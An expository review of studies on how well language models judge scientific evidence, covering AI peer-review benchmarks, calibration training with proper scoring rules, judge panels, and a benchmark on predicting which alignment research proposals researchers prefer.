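Part of a peer reviewer's job is to decide whether a paper's results support its conclusions. A model can write a fluent review without deciding this. Suppose a paper tests a probe for deception on one set of scripted lies, and its abstract concludes that the probe detects deception. A plausible review might praise the writing and ask for more baselines and a larger model, requests that would suit almost any paper in the field, without mentioning that the conclusion is broader than the evidence.

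That review accepts an unsupported conclusion. A reviewer can also fail by objecting to something the paper never claimed. If the abstract had said only that the probe separated these lies from honest answers, a reviewer would be wrong to fault the paper for not showing that the probe detects deception in general. The first failure harms readers, who trust and cite an untested claim, usually without knowing it, while the second harms authors, who may run needless experiments or have a sound paper rejected. Authors can at least see the objection and answer it.

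### Linking criticisms to claims

In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can connect criticisms to the claims they dispute. They collected 60 reviews of 41 papers that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejected in 2023 and 2024. Experts marked 168 passages that dispute something the paper claims, and matched 120 of them to specific claims.

In the first task, a model receives a reviewer's criticism and picks out the claims that the criticism disputes, the reverse of the evidence linking in CLAIM-BENCH. All four models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1, all long since replaced) agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other. But the experts' average F1 for choosing exactly the same claims was only 0.29 on a pilot set of five reviews, so a model could often differ from one expert and match another.

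In the second task, the model labels the criticism, for example as a complaint about insufficient or contradictory evidence, and may rewrite it to be more specific. In the third task, the model gets only the claim and the paper and has to find a weakness itself. The table compares the labels from these two tasks with the experts' labels, using Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement like kappa. The last column shows how often GPT-4o, used as a judge, classified the weakness a model found as different from the reviewer's.

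| Model | "Insufficient evidence", criticism supplied | The same, from scratch | "Contradictory evidence", criticism supplied | The same, from scratch | Different weakness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 0.67 | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 81 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 83 |

The models could recognise a complaint about insufficient evidence when a person had already made it, but on their own they usually criticised something else. Those criticisms weren't necessarily wrong, but Ou and colleagues found that many were generic and that some wrongly denied that the paper discussed the claim.

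Rewriting the reviewers' criticisms rarely helped either. On 20 examples per model, human judges most often saw no difference in how specific the original and the rewrite were. Some rewrites removed the line number or quotation that showed which claim the reviewer meant.

In the third task, reviewers had disputed every claim, and the prompt told the model to describe a weakness. The task therefore could not test whether a model would approve an unsupported claim or criticize a sound one.

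### Errors that authors have admitted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark in which models look for errors in papers without any hint of where they are. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors acknowledged, 59 of which led to corrections and 32 to retractions. The best model at the time, o3, found 21.1 per cent of the 91 errors, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each found about 6 per cent. Only 6.1 per cent of the errors o3 reported matched one on the list. Repeated attempts turned up different errors, and o3 found 38 per cent of the 91 at least once in four tries.

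Newer models do better, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has also since been succeeded, found more than half of the faulty equations and proofs in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. This figure is not directly comparable with the original SPOT scores, and part of the difference comes from counting only equation and proof errors. The older model o3 found 63 per cent of such errors across all fields when it had four attempts.

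SPOT provides little evidence about whether models notice that an experiment fails to support a theory. Of the 91 errors, 82 are faulty derivations, duplicated figures or numbers that don't match, and only six involve statistics or the design of an experiment. A faulty proof does leave a theorem unsupported, but finding one doesn't require judging experimental evidence.

The figure of 6.1 per cent may also be too low, because SPOT counts every reported error that isn't on its list as false. Son and colleagues think that models rarely find real errors outside the list, but *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) notes a documented case and warns that the figure is not the share of criticisms that are true. There may be many more such cases. According to Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, a December 2025 study called *To Err is Human* used a model to check published AI papers and found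 an average of 4.66 mistakes in each. Human checkers confirmed 83 per cent of the reported mistakes. SPOT lists about 1.1 errors per paper, so if its papers contained 4.66 each, a perfect checker would score only about 24 per cent on this measure.

### Planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in good papers so that they don't have to rely on authors' admissions. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* a system they built for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence. The system examines a paper in five stages, drafts a review, criticises the draft and revises it. They tested it on 783 flaws that a language model had inserted into papers from the previous year's conference. The table compares the percentage of flaws identified by the system's reviews with the percentage identified by reviews written from a single prompt.

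| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper frames its problem) | 35 | 67 |
| Presentation | 42 | 57 |
| Evaluations (whether the experiments suffice) | 52 | 75 |
| Correctness | 61 | 76 |
| Significance | 26 | 45 |
| All | 43 | 64 |

The system caught three quarters of the flaws in evaluations, the category closest to whether results support conclusions. It did worst on significance, where the stage devoted to that topic caught 53 per cent of the flaws, but the final review left out some of them.

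Real flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying subtlety in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. In Zhang, Qiu and colleagues' study, almost none of the model-written reviews identified the real contradictions.

The share of planted errors caught also doesn't measure false alarms. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) gives both the errors caught and the total number of findings for models that reviewed ten papers containing 100 planted errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 60 and reported 356 findings. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, caught 52 and reported 227 findings with extended thinking. If each caught error accounts for one finding, Sonnet 4.6 reported about 30 other problems per paper and Opus 4.8 about 17. Some of these are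 presumably real flaws in the original papers, but an editor would have to check them to find out which.

### Why most flags can be false

When an error is rare, even a fairly accurate reviewer can raise more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 40 have a main conclusion that their results do not support. If a model flags 75 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the 960 sound papers, it raises 30 correct flags and 96 false ones, so only about 24 per cent of its flags are correct.

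The flag is still good evidence, since it is 7.5 times as likely for an unsupported conclusion as for a sound one (nearly 9 decibans). But the initial odds that a conclusion was unsupported were only 1 to 24. On a benchmark where half the papers had unsupported conclusions, 88 per cent of the same model's flags would be right. For even half of its flags to be right at the journal, the model would have to flag no more than about 3 per cent of the sound papers.

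The harm from false flags depends on what people do with them. If an editor spends an hour checking each flagged paper, finding the 30 errors takes 126 hours, or about four hours each. Checking all 1,000 papers with the same care would take 25 hours per error. The model saves the editor a lot of work, even though most of its flags are wrong and it misses ten of the errors. If the editor instead rejects every flagged paper, 96 sound papers are rejected. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) advises developers not to post model-written reviews online until someone has checked them for false positives.

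### Agreement with expert reviewers

The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate working papers in economics and social science and rate them on seven criteria, and it publishes the results. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro the same instructions and compared its ratings of 45 papers with the experts'. They measured agreement with rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the papers in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

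When pairs of experts rated papers' overall quality, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43. GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average, but an average is less noisy than one person's rating and so easier to match. Klotzbücher and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a correlation of 0.44, about the same as between two experts. GPT-5 Pro rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts on a 100-point scale and avoided extreme ratings.

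The criterion closest to judging whether a result bears on a claim is "claims and evidence". On this criterion, experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, and GPT-5 Pro's ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with the experts' average. The same kind of correction would lower the second figure to about 0.33, but with so few papers, the gap between 0.40 and 0.33 could easily be chance. The agreement also doesn't show how the model reached its ratings. Well-written papers by careful researchers tend to have well-supported conclusions, so a model could rank papers much as experts do without checking whether any particular conclusion follows.

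The criticisms are more informative. For 14 papers, the researchers compared the main issues that a newer model, GPT-5.2 Pro, raised with those the experts had agreed on. The model raised nearly all of the experts' concerns about some papers and missed important ones about others. GPT-5.2 Pro also judged which of its own issues matched the experts'. The study's supplement, *Results*, notes that a model's issue may be valid even if it matches nothing on the experts' list, because the list contains only the concerns that the Unjournal's managers prioritized.

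In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours directly rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the official reviewers and some from models. A criticism counted as correct if it was clear and the problem was really in the paper, so an objection to something the authors never claimed counted as incorrect. The last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and backed by enough evidence.

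| Reviewer | Correct (%) | Correct, significant and well supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human for each paper | 92.3 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7 | 53.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9 | 50.2 |
| Lowest-rated human for each paper | 79.1 | 36.2 |

About one in seven of GPT-5.2's criticisms was wrong or unclear, compared with one in thirteen from the best human reviewer and one in five from the worst. When the models were right, their points tended to matter more than the human reviewers'. Kim and colleagues limited the models to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. They describe this limit as a stricter standard, but it could equally have helped the models, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out the doubtful ones.

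The scientists traced most of the incorrect criticisms to three kinds of error: misunderstanding the methods of a subfield, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor problems. All three can lead a reviewer to object to a sound conclusion. For example, a model may treat a missing control as a flaw when a chemist may know that nobody in the field runs that control because an earlier result made it unnecessary.

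### What conference participants liked

AAAI-26 ran the first test of model-written reviews across a whole conference. In late 2025, the organisers' system wrote one review, labelled as AI-written, for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each paper also received at least two human reviews. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations. The system reviewed all the papers within a day, for less than a dollar each.

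Authors and reviewers then returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review, rating their agreement with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points nobody had considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38) and to contain technical errors of their own (0.22). In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

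These answers show what people thought of the reviews, but nobody checked whether the criticisms were correct. The respondents chose to take part and knew which reviews were written by AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers did, perhaps partly because those reviews could not recommend rejection. Among the reviewers and the senior members who oversee them, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49 per cent that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

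Every paper received an AI review, so there was no comparison group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions. A randomised study at ICLR 2025, another machine-learning conference, tested a more limited use. A model gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews but, as Biswas and colleagues point out, did not write official reviews itself.

### Human reviewers also disagree and miss errors

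Human reviewers are an imperfect standard too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 49.5 per cent in 2014 and 50.6 per cent in 2021. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer's criticisms covered only 26 per cent of the first reviewer's, and a model's covered 27 per cent. About a quarter of the models' criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised, and 82 per cent of those were correct. The reviewers had missed many real problems, although these were less often highly significant than the problems that people and models both found.

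This is a good reply to anyone who would reject model reviewers just because they make mistakes. It supports adding a model to a human panel more strongly than using a panel of models, because different models tend to raise the same points. In Kim and colleagues' study, two models' criticisms of a paper overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for two people. Three models together commented on 83 per cent of the points human reviewers had criticised, but made the same criticism only 46 per cent of the time.

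Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of missing an unsupported conclusion. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, all three will miss it half the time. An editor who sees the same objection in three reviews from one model may also count it as three pieces of evidence when it is closer to one.

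Human panels may already be losing some of their independence. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) reports that the overlap between criticisms in different reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 12.0 per cent for the 2026 conference to 21.3 per cent for 2027. Pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written overlapped more than unflagged pairs. The detector flags about 40 per cent of human reviews that a model has polished, so some of the flagged reviews may contain a person's own criticisms. Still, overlap between unflagged reviews rose by only 3.7 points, compared with 9.3 points overall.

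### Which review tasks to hand over

The evidence is strongest for using models to check papers before submission, particularly for errors in proofs, equations and numbers. Authors know what they meant to claim, so they can usually dismiss a mistaken objection quickly. The models Kim and colleagues tested were also good enough to serve as an extra reviewer if an editor checks their criticisms. Even the old models in CLAIMCHECK could help an editor sort criticisms that people had already written, since their labels agreed with the experts' about as well as the experts' labels agreed with each other.

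Editors should not treat a favourable review from a model as proof that a paper's conclusions follow from its results. In the journal example, the lack of a flag lowers the probability of an unsupported conclusion from 4 per cent to about 1, but this depends on the assumption that the model catches three quarters of them. No study has established such a rate for real papers with sound data but conclusions that go too far. The evidence also does not justify rejecting a paper because of a model's unchecked objection, or replacing a whole panel with models.

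A better test would start with papers whose conclusions experts consider justified. Researchers would make a second version of each paper, changing only the conclusion so that it overstates the result, for example from "separated these lies from honest answers" to "detects deception". Models and human reviewers would each see one version of a paper, and overstated conclusions would be as rare in the test as they are in practice. Researchers could then count how many overstated conclusions each group accepted and how often it objected to claims that were not in the paper.

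## Whether training and fixed procedures reduce the errors

The elicitation view holds that models already have most of the ability to weigh evidence. If so, the right training or procedure should correct many of their errors. In the most detailed test of training, Igoe and colleagues trained models on 96,000 biological hypotheses with known outcomes from EDB-Bio.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

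Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of a model called Ibis0, all starting from the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. One version states a probability immediately, one reasons in writing first, and the third is a classifier that outputs a number without any text. The two versions that write their answers earned a reward for each one:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Statisticians call this kind of reward a strictly proper scoring rule, because a forecaster can expect the highest reward only by stating the probability that the evidence seems to justify. Suppose a group of hypotheses look alike to a model, and 70 per cent of them are true. The table shows the reward it would receive on them.

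| Stated probability | Reward if true | Reward if false | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Without the square, the model would learn to claim certainty. If the reward were 1 minus the unsquared distance from the outcome, and the outcome had a 70% chance of occurring, stating 0.7 would earn 0.58 on average and stating 1.0 would earn 0.70. The classifier learned from a different proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

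The next table compares the results with those of untrained models. The middle column shows the Brier score after adjusting the stated probabilities with a fixed rule fitted to known outcomes from the same collection.

| Model | Brier score | Brier score after adjustment | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.661 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.773 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.733 |
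| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.820 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.752 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.737 |

The classifier had the best Brier score and AUROC, ahead of two much larger models. But the adjustment alone closes more than three quarters of the gap in Brier score between Claude Opus 5 and the classifier, so most of that gap came from how Opus 5 scaled its probabilities.

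The classifier's better ranking comes partly from how well it could predict the answer before seeing any results. On the GWAS collection of genetic associations, it gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before it saw any results, and 16 results added only 0.05. On DepMap it started near 0.5 and gained 0.18. For 53 per cent of the GWAS test hypotheses, the deciding measurement had appeared in the training material as evidence for another hypothesis. Leaving out all such hypotheses changed the trained models' average Brier scores by at most 0.005, so memorised measurements explain little. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability on GWAS to genetic variants that people tend to inherit together, which have similar associations.

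The classifier also still overreacted to individual results, with a slope of 0.41, where 1 means updates of the right size. The version that answers without reasoning had a slope of 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. However, it did not change its probability after 68 per cent of results, and the slope excludes those cases. It also combined conflicting results more consistently than the classifier, missing the sum of their separate weights by 0.9 decibans, compared with 4.2 for the classifier and 7.5 for Qwen3 before training.

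### Training on one field and testing on another

Igoe and colleagues trained each classifier on two of the three collections and tested it on the third, to see what carries over to an unfamiliar field. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained.

| Collection left out | Brier score before training | Trained on the other two | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept (%) | Ranking gain kept (%) |
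|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86 | 10 |
| DepMap | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64 | 0 |
| GWAS | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58 | −7 |

The classifiers kept more than half of the calibration gain but essentially none of the gain in telling true hypotheses from false ones. Only the classifier tested on DepMap clearly beat a constant forecast of 0.5, which scores 0.25.

Even the calibration may not reflect a general skill, because half of the hypotheses in every collection are true. Suppose an untrained model gives every hypothesis a probability of 0.2. On a balanced collection its Brier score is 0.34, and it can improve to 0.25 just by learning to answer 0.5 every time. If only 10 per cent of the hypotheses were true, close to the natural rate in Tahoe and DepMap, the same change would worsen its score from 0.10 to 0.25. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balance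 may account for the transfer. Testing on a collection with a different share of true hypotheses would show whether it does.

These results support the elicitation view much more strongly for calibration than for ranking. Training a model this way would require settled hypotheses from each new field, and young fields have few of them.

### Choosing the next experiment

Better probabilities can also help a model choose experiments. Igoe and colleagues built a procedure for this. For each candidate experiment, the classifier first estimates the probability of a positive result. A second trained model then generates one positive and one negative result, and the classifier gives the probabilities it would assign after each. The procedure picks the experiment that should leave the least uncertainty.

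Suppose the classifier starts with a probability of 0.5, which is one bit of uncertainty, and both results of an experiment are equally likely. An experiment that would move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2 provides 0.28 bits of information, while one that would move it only to 0.55 or 0.45 provides 0.007 bits.

The first experiment chosen this way was about 2.5 times as informative as the best prompted model's choice, although the researchers measured informativeness with the classifier itself. Reaching a given level of belief in the correct answer took 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments with this procedure than with random selection. On Tahoe, the procedure and the best frontier model were statistically tied. When the researchers asked Ibis0 directly to name the best experiment, it did no better than untrained models, so training helped only when combined with the explicit calculation. That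 calculation takes five model calls per candidate, or 80 for a choice among 16 experiments, compared with one for prompting.

### Recording every change of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a procedure that needs no training, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent registers each hypothesis with a testable prediction and an initial probability. After a test, it records the result as supporting, refuting or inconclusive, and gives a new probability with reasons. If the result comes from a computation or analysis, the software accepts the new probability only when the agent certifies that the result is trustworthy. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. It shelves hypotheses it can't test further, and the software keeps every entry.

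The agent worked on materials science questions, such as which crystal structure a machine-learned simulator predicts for each compound in a family, and why. In one task, it proposed that the electronic states of two metals explain how the metals are arranged in certain crystals. After testing, it lowered its probability for this explanation from 0.50 to 0.14. Its probability for a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and it turned to other explanations.

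Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this agent with one that planned its work without the protocol, running each three times with GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its research steps on tests and none on updating a stated belief. With the protocol, a change of belief followed evidence 78 per cent of the time. Part of this difference comes from the measure, which counts a belief update whenever the protocol's own tool changes a probability. The protocol improved the record of the agent's reasoning, but its effect on correctness is unknown because the researchers did not compare how often the two agents' answers were correct.

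The record shows some weaknesses. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended as supported, which could mean that the agent judged them well or that it never tested them severely. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for support. Yet a merged hypothesis that requires four independent parts to be true, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 0.66. A reader of the log can question such a number, but the protocol leaves the judgement to the agent, which also certifies its own evidence. The protocol also depends on the model using it. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

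### Separate checks and permission to abstain

A second model could check the evidence independently. In the fact-checking procedure that Pavlíček and colleagues tested, software confirms that each proposed quotation exists. An auditor model then judges what the quotation shows, without being told which side it is meant to support. The table compares this audit with simpler uses of the same model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on 300 claims.

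| Procedure | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 186 | 3,800 |
| Majority of five readings | 196 | 18,700 |
| Audit alone | 164 | 17,200 |
| One reading, overruled when the audit reaches a verdict | 195 | 21,000 |

The audit alone did worse than a single reading because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading had right. Used as a second opinion, it helped slightly, but no more than asking the same model five times. It did little to reduce overclaimed relevance. With the annotated evidence removed, the audit still reached a verdict on 38 claims, compared with 43 for the single reading, a difference that could be due to chance.

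Rigid rules also prevented some correct answers. One claim was that tourism makes up 24 per cent of Kenya's GDP, but the evidence gave figures between 8 and 11 per cent. Three of the models, judging alone, rejected the claim. Every version of the audit abstained, in at least one case because a rule blocked numerical comparisons when the claim did not state the period.

A narrower check worked better in Yang and Wang's engineering problems. Claude Opus 5 rejected every impossible design when asked only whether the design was possible. That check had one clear criterion, which judgements of relevance usually lack.

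Letting a model abstain reduces errors only if the model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split claims into conditions, checked each condition with a small entailment model and withheld answers when confidence was low. They report that abstaining often halved the error rate among the remaining answers. But on biomedical questions, withholding the least confident fifth of answers slightly raised the error rate for all six models, from 52 to 56 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Any large reduction in errors must therefore have required withholding many more answers. Splitting didn't help on these questions either. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 35 per cent with splitting and 55 per cent when the system checked each question whole.

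Their results on SciFact are harder to use. A version that ignored the evidence and always gave the noncommittal answer scored 100 per cent, which implies that every claim in the sample was labelled "not enough information". The full system scored about 40 per cent, so it reached an unsupported verdict on about 60 per cent.

### Judges from different families

Combining models from different developers should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on everyday entailment questions, each labelled by 100 people. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth roughly

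k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 per cent of the questions.

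Those models are old, but newer ones may be no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten judges provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that the most accurate frontier models were more likely to make the same errors, even across providers. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel clearly beat its best member. Pavlíček and colleagues found that using an auditor from a different model family did not help. Their Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma judges were both wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

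Mixing model families is better justified when models grade other models' work. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that four older open models favoured answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A mixed panel can dilute this bias. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors on a small set of trusted examples before relying on a panel's agreement.

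### What each remedy corrects

| Remedy | Error it addresses | Effect found | Main cost | Tried on theoretical claims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a proper scoring rule | Wrong strength | Large, within fields used in training | Thousands of settled hypotheses | No |
| Calculating which experiment is most informative | Misjudged relevance, before results are known | Moderate, varies by field | Two trained models and five calls per candidate | No |
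| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol | Potentially all four, by exposing them | Better record, correctness not compared | Extra steps and a capable model | Yes, about a simulator |
| Blind audit of quotations | Overclaimed relevance | Little or none | About five times the tokens of one reading | No |
| Abstaining when confidence is low | Overclaimed relevance | Uncertain | Unanswered questions | No |
| Judges from different families | Errors that the judges do not share | Little gain over the best judge | One call per judge | No |

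These studies did not count direction errors or scope errors before and after applying a remedy. Training on EDB-Bio may reduce direction errors, since a model that reads an increase as a decrease will lose reward, but the published averages don't show how often individual updates went the wrong way. The training is less likely to reduce scope errors, because every EDB-Bio hypothesis predicts a single measurement, leaving no broader claim for the model to overstate.

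Proper scoring is also hard to extend to theories, because a disputed theory may have no outcome to score against for decades. Training on expert ratings instead would reward a model for repeating any mistakes the experts share.

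## How well models judge alignment research and arguments

Few of the many theoretical claims in alignment research have been settled, so researchers test models' judgement in this field by comparing it with experts'. On one benchmark from August 2026, models predict which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer, and most do no better than guessing. On another, models rate how well a critique refutes an argument, and the best agree fairly well with experts.

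### Predicting which proposals researchers prefer

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, started with 93 research proposals that people had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal and wrote questions that might have motivated it. One question is what research would help a team whose defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI will read) do well on benchmarks but fail against new kinds of attack after deployment.

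For each question, Opus 4.6 wrote 80 new proposals in batches of four and kept the one it graded highest in each batch. It then picked three of the remaining 20, with some human guidance, looking for variety and for similarity to the human-written proposals. This produced 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

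Baig and colleagues looked for clear preferences by keeping pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence after discussion. The two proposals could come from different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. They then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs.

Baig and colleagues then compared each label with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. The scores agreed with the label 77 per cent of the time. Often nobody else had scored both proposals in a pair, so the comparison used one researcher's score for the first and another's for the second. Baig and colleagues think this makes the 77 per cent figure slightly too low, because people use a five-point scale differently. The figure could have been anywhere from 70 to 82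 per cent if they had removed a different selection of pairs to meet the limit.

The table shows the accuracy of eight of the 19 models, in per cent. The first column averages each model's answers with and without the motivating questions.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Different questions (74 pairs), shown | Same question (18 pairs), shown | Same question, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other researchers | 77 | 76 | 82 | not tested |
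| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 69 | 31 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 59 | 66 | 33 | 53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 58 | 57 | 28 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56 | 60 | 67 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 52 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48 | 49 | 28 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 | 47 | 22 | 56 |

If 19 models had guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60 per cent and the worst about 40. The actual scores average 52 per cent and cover almost exactly that range, so the ranking means little. Fable 5's result is slightly more credible, because its accuracy rose from 48 per cent at low reasoning effort to 60 per cent at the highest. Its accuracy rose by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time, although both tests used the same 92 pairs. Several of the models, including Fable 5, already have successors.

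The instructions also affected the models' scores. The standard prompt told models to predict one anonymous researcher's score. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own judgement instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 62 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 52 to 46 and Fable 5's stayed at 60.

### What the models rewarded

Baig and colleagues told the researchers that every proposal answered its question well enough, and that they should judge the project itself. The models were given the same instructions but often favoured the proposal that better answered the question. For example, one invented proposal on prompt injection would expand the team's benchmark with attacks that had succeeded, and another would study which kinds of benchmark predict how well a defence handles new attacks. The first answers the question more directly, but researchers might prefer the second because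 attackers can keep changing their methods.

When both proposals came from the same question, 42 per cent of five models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5 per cent when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised these models' average accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs from 29 to 47 per cent, which is still no better than chance. Judging proposals by how well they answered the question may explain why the models did worse than chance on these pairs, but hiding the question did not bring their accuracy close to the researchers'.

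Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the stated probability, by an average of 25 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 4 for Fable 5. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since Qwen3.7-Max's answers moved by 16 points even when it saw the same pair again in the same order. Models that were more sensitive to order tended to be less accurate, even though the scores average over both orders.

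Models may also give too little weight to things they can judge. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to carry out and which was more novel. The models' overall preferences correlated strongly with their importance ratings (0.56 to 0.83), but those ratings correlated only weakly with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty ratings matched the labels better (0.36 to 0.51), yet had almost no positive correlation with the models' overall preferences. This gives the elicitation view some support, because the models could produce useful information that they did not use when choosing.

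Showing models the researchers' earlier scores and comments did not reliably improve their accuracy. It raised Kimi K3's accuracy from 59 to 66 per cent but lowered Opus 5's from 51 to 41. The models' explanations often relied on crude rules based on, for example, which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### How far the researchers agree

Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement reached 68 per cent for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Neither discussion nor confidence alone raised agreement that far, as the table shows.

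| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion (%) | Agreement after discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any confidence | 53 | 49 |
| Strong confidence only | 59 | 68 |

Averaging two discussion partners' scores, without using their revisions, gave 57 per cent agreement, so discussion seems to do more than cancel out random differences. It may have helped researchers recognise which of their preferences to be confident in. But the 68 per cent figure comes from about 60 comparisons, and the rise from 59 per cent could be chance. Requiring a gap of two points raised agreement further, to 83 per cent for proposals on the same question and 79 per cent for those on different questions.

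Fable 5 used recordings of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements between researchers by their likely main cause. In 17 per cent, one researcher had misread the proposal; in 9 per cent, one did not know about relevant earlier work; and in 6 per cent, both found the text confusing. More careful reading and clearer writing could resolve many of these disagreements.

Disagreements in the two largest categories are harder to resolve. In 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21 per cent they weighted importance, novelty and ease differently. Careful readers can disagree because their expectations differ, just as they can when they trust a probe's test labels to different degrees. Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers to judge only proposals in their own narrow areas, which might reduce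 disagreements caused by unfamiliarity but would not remove differences in values.

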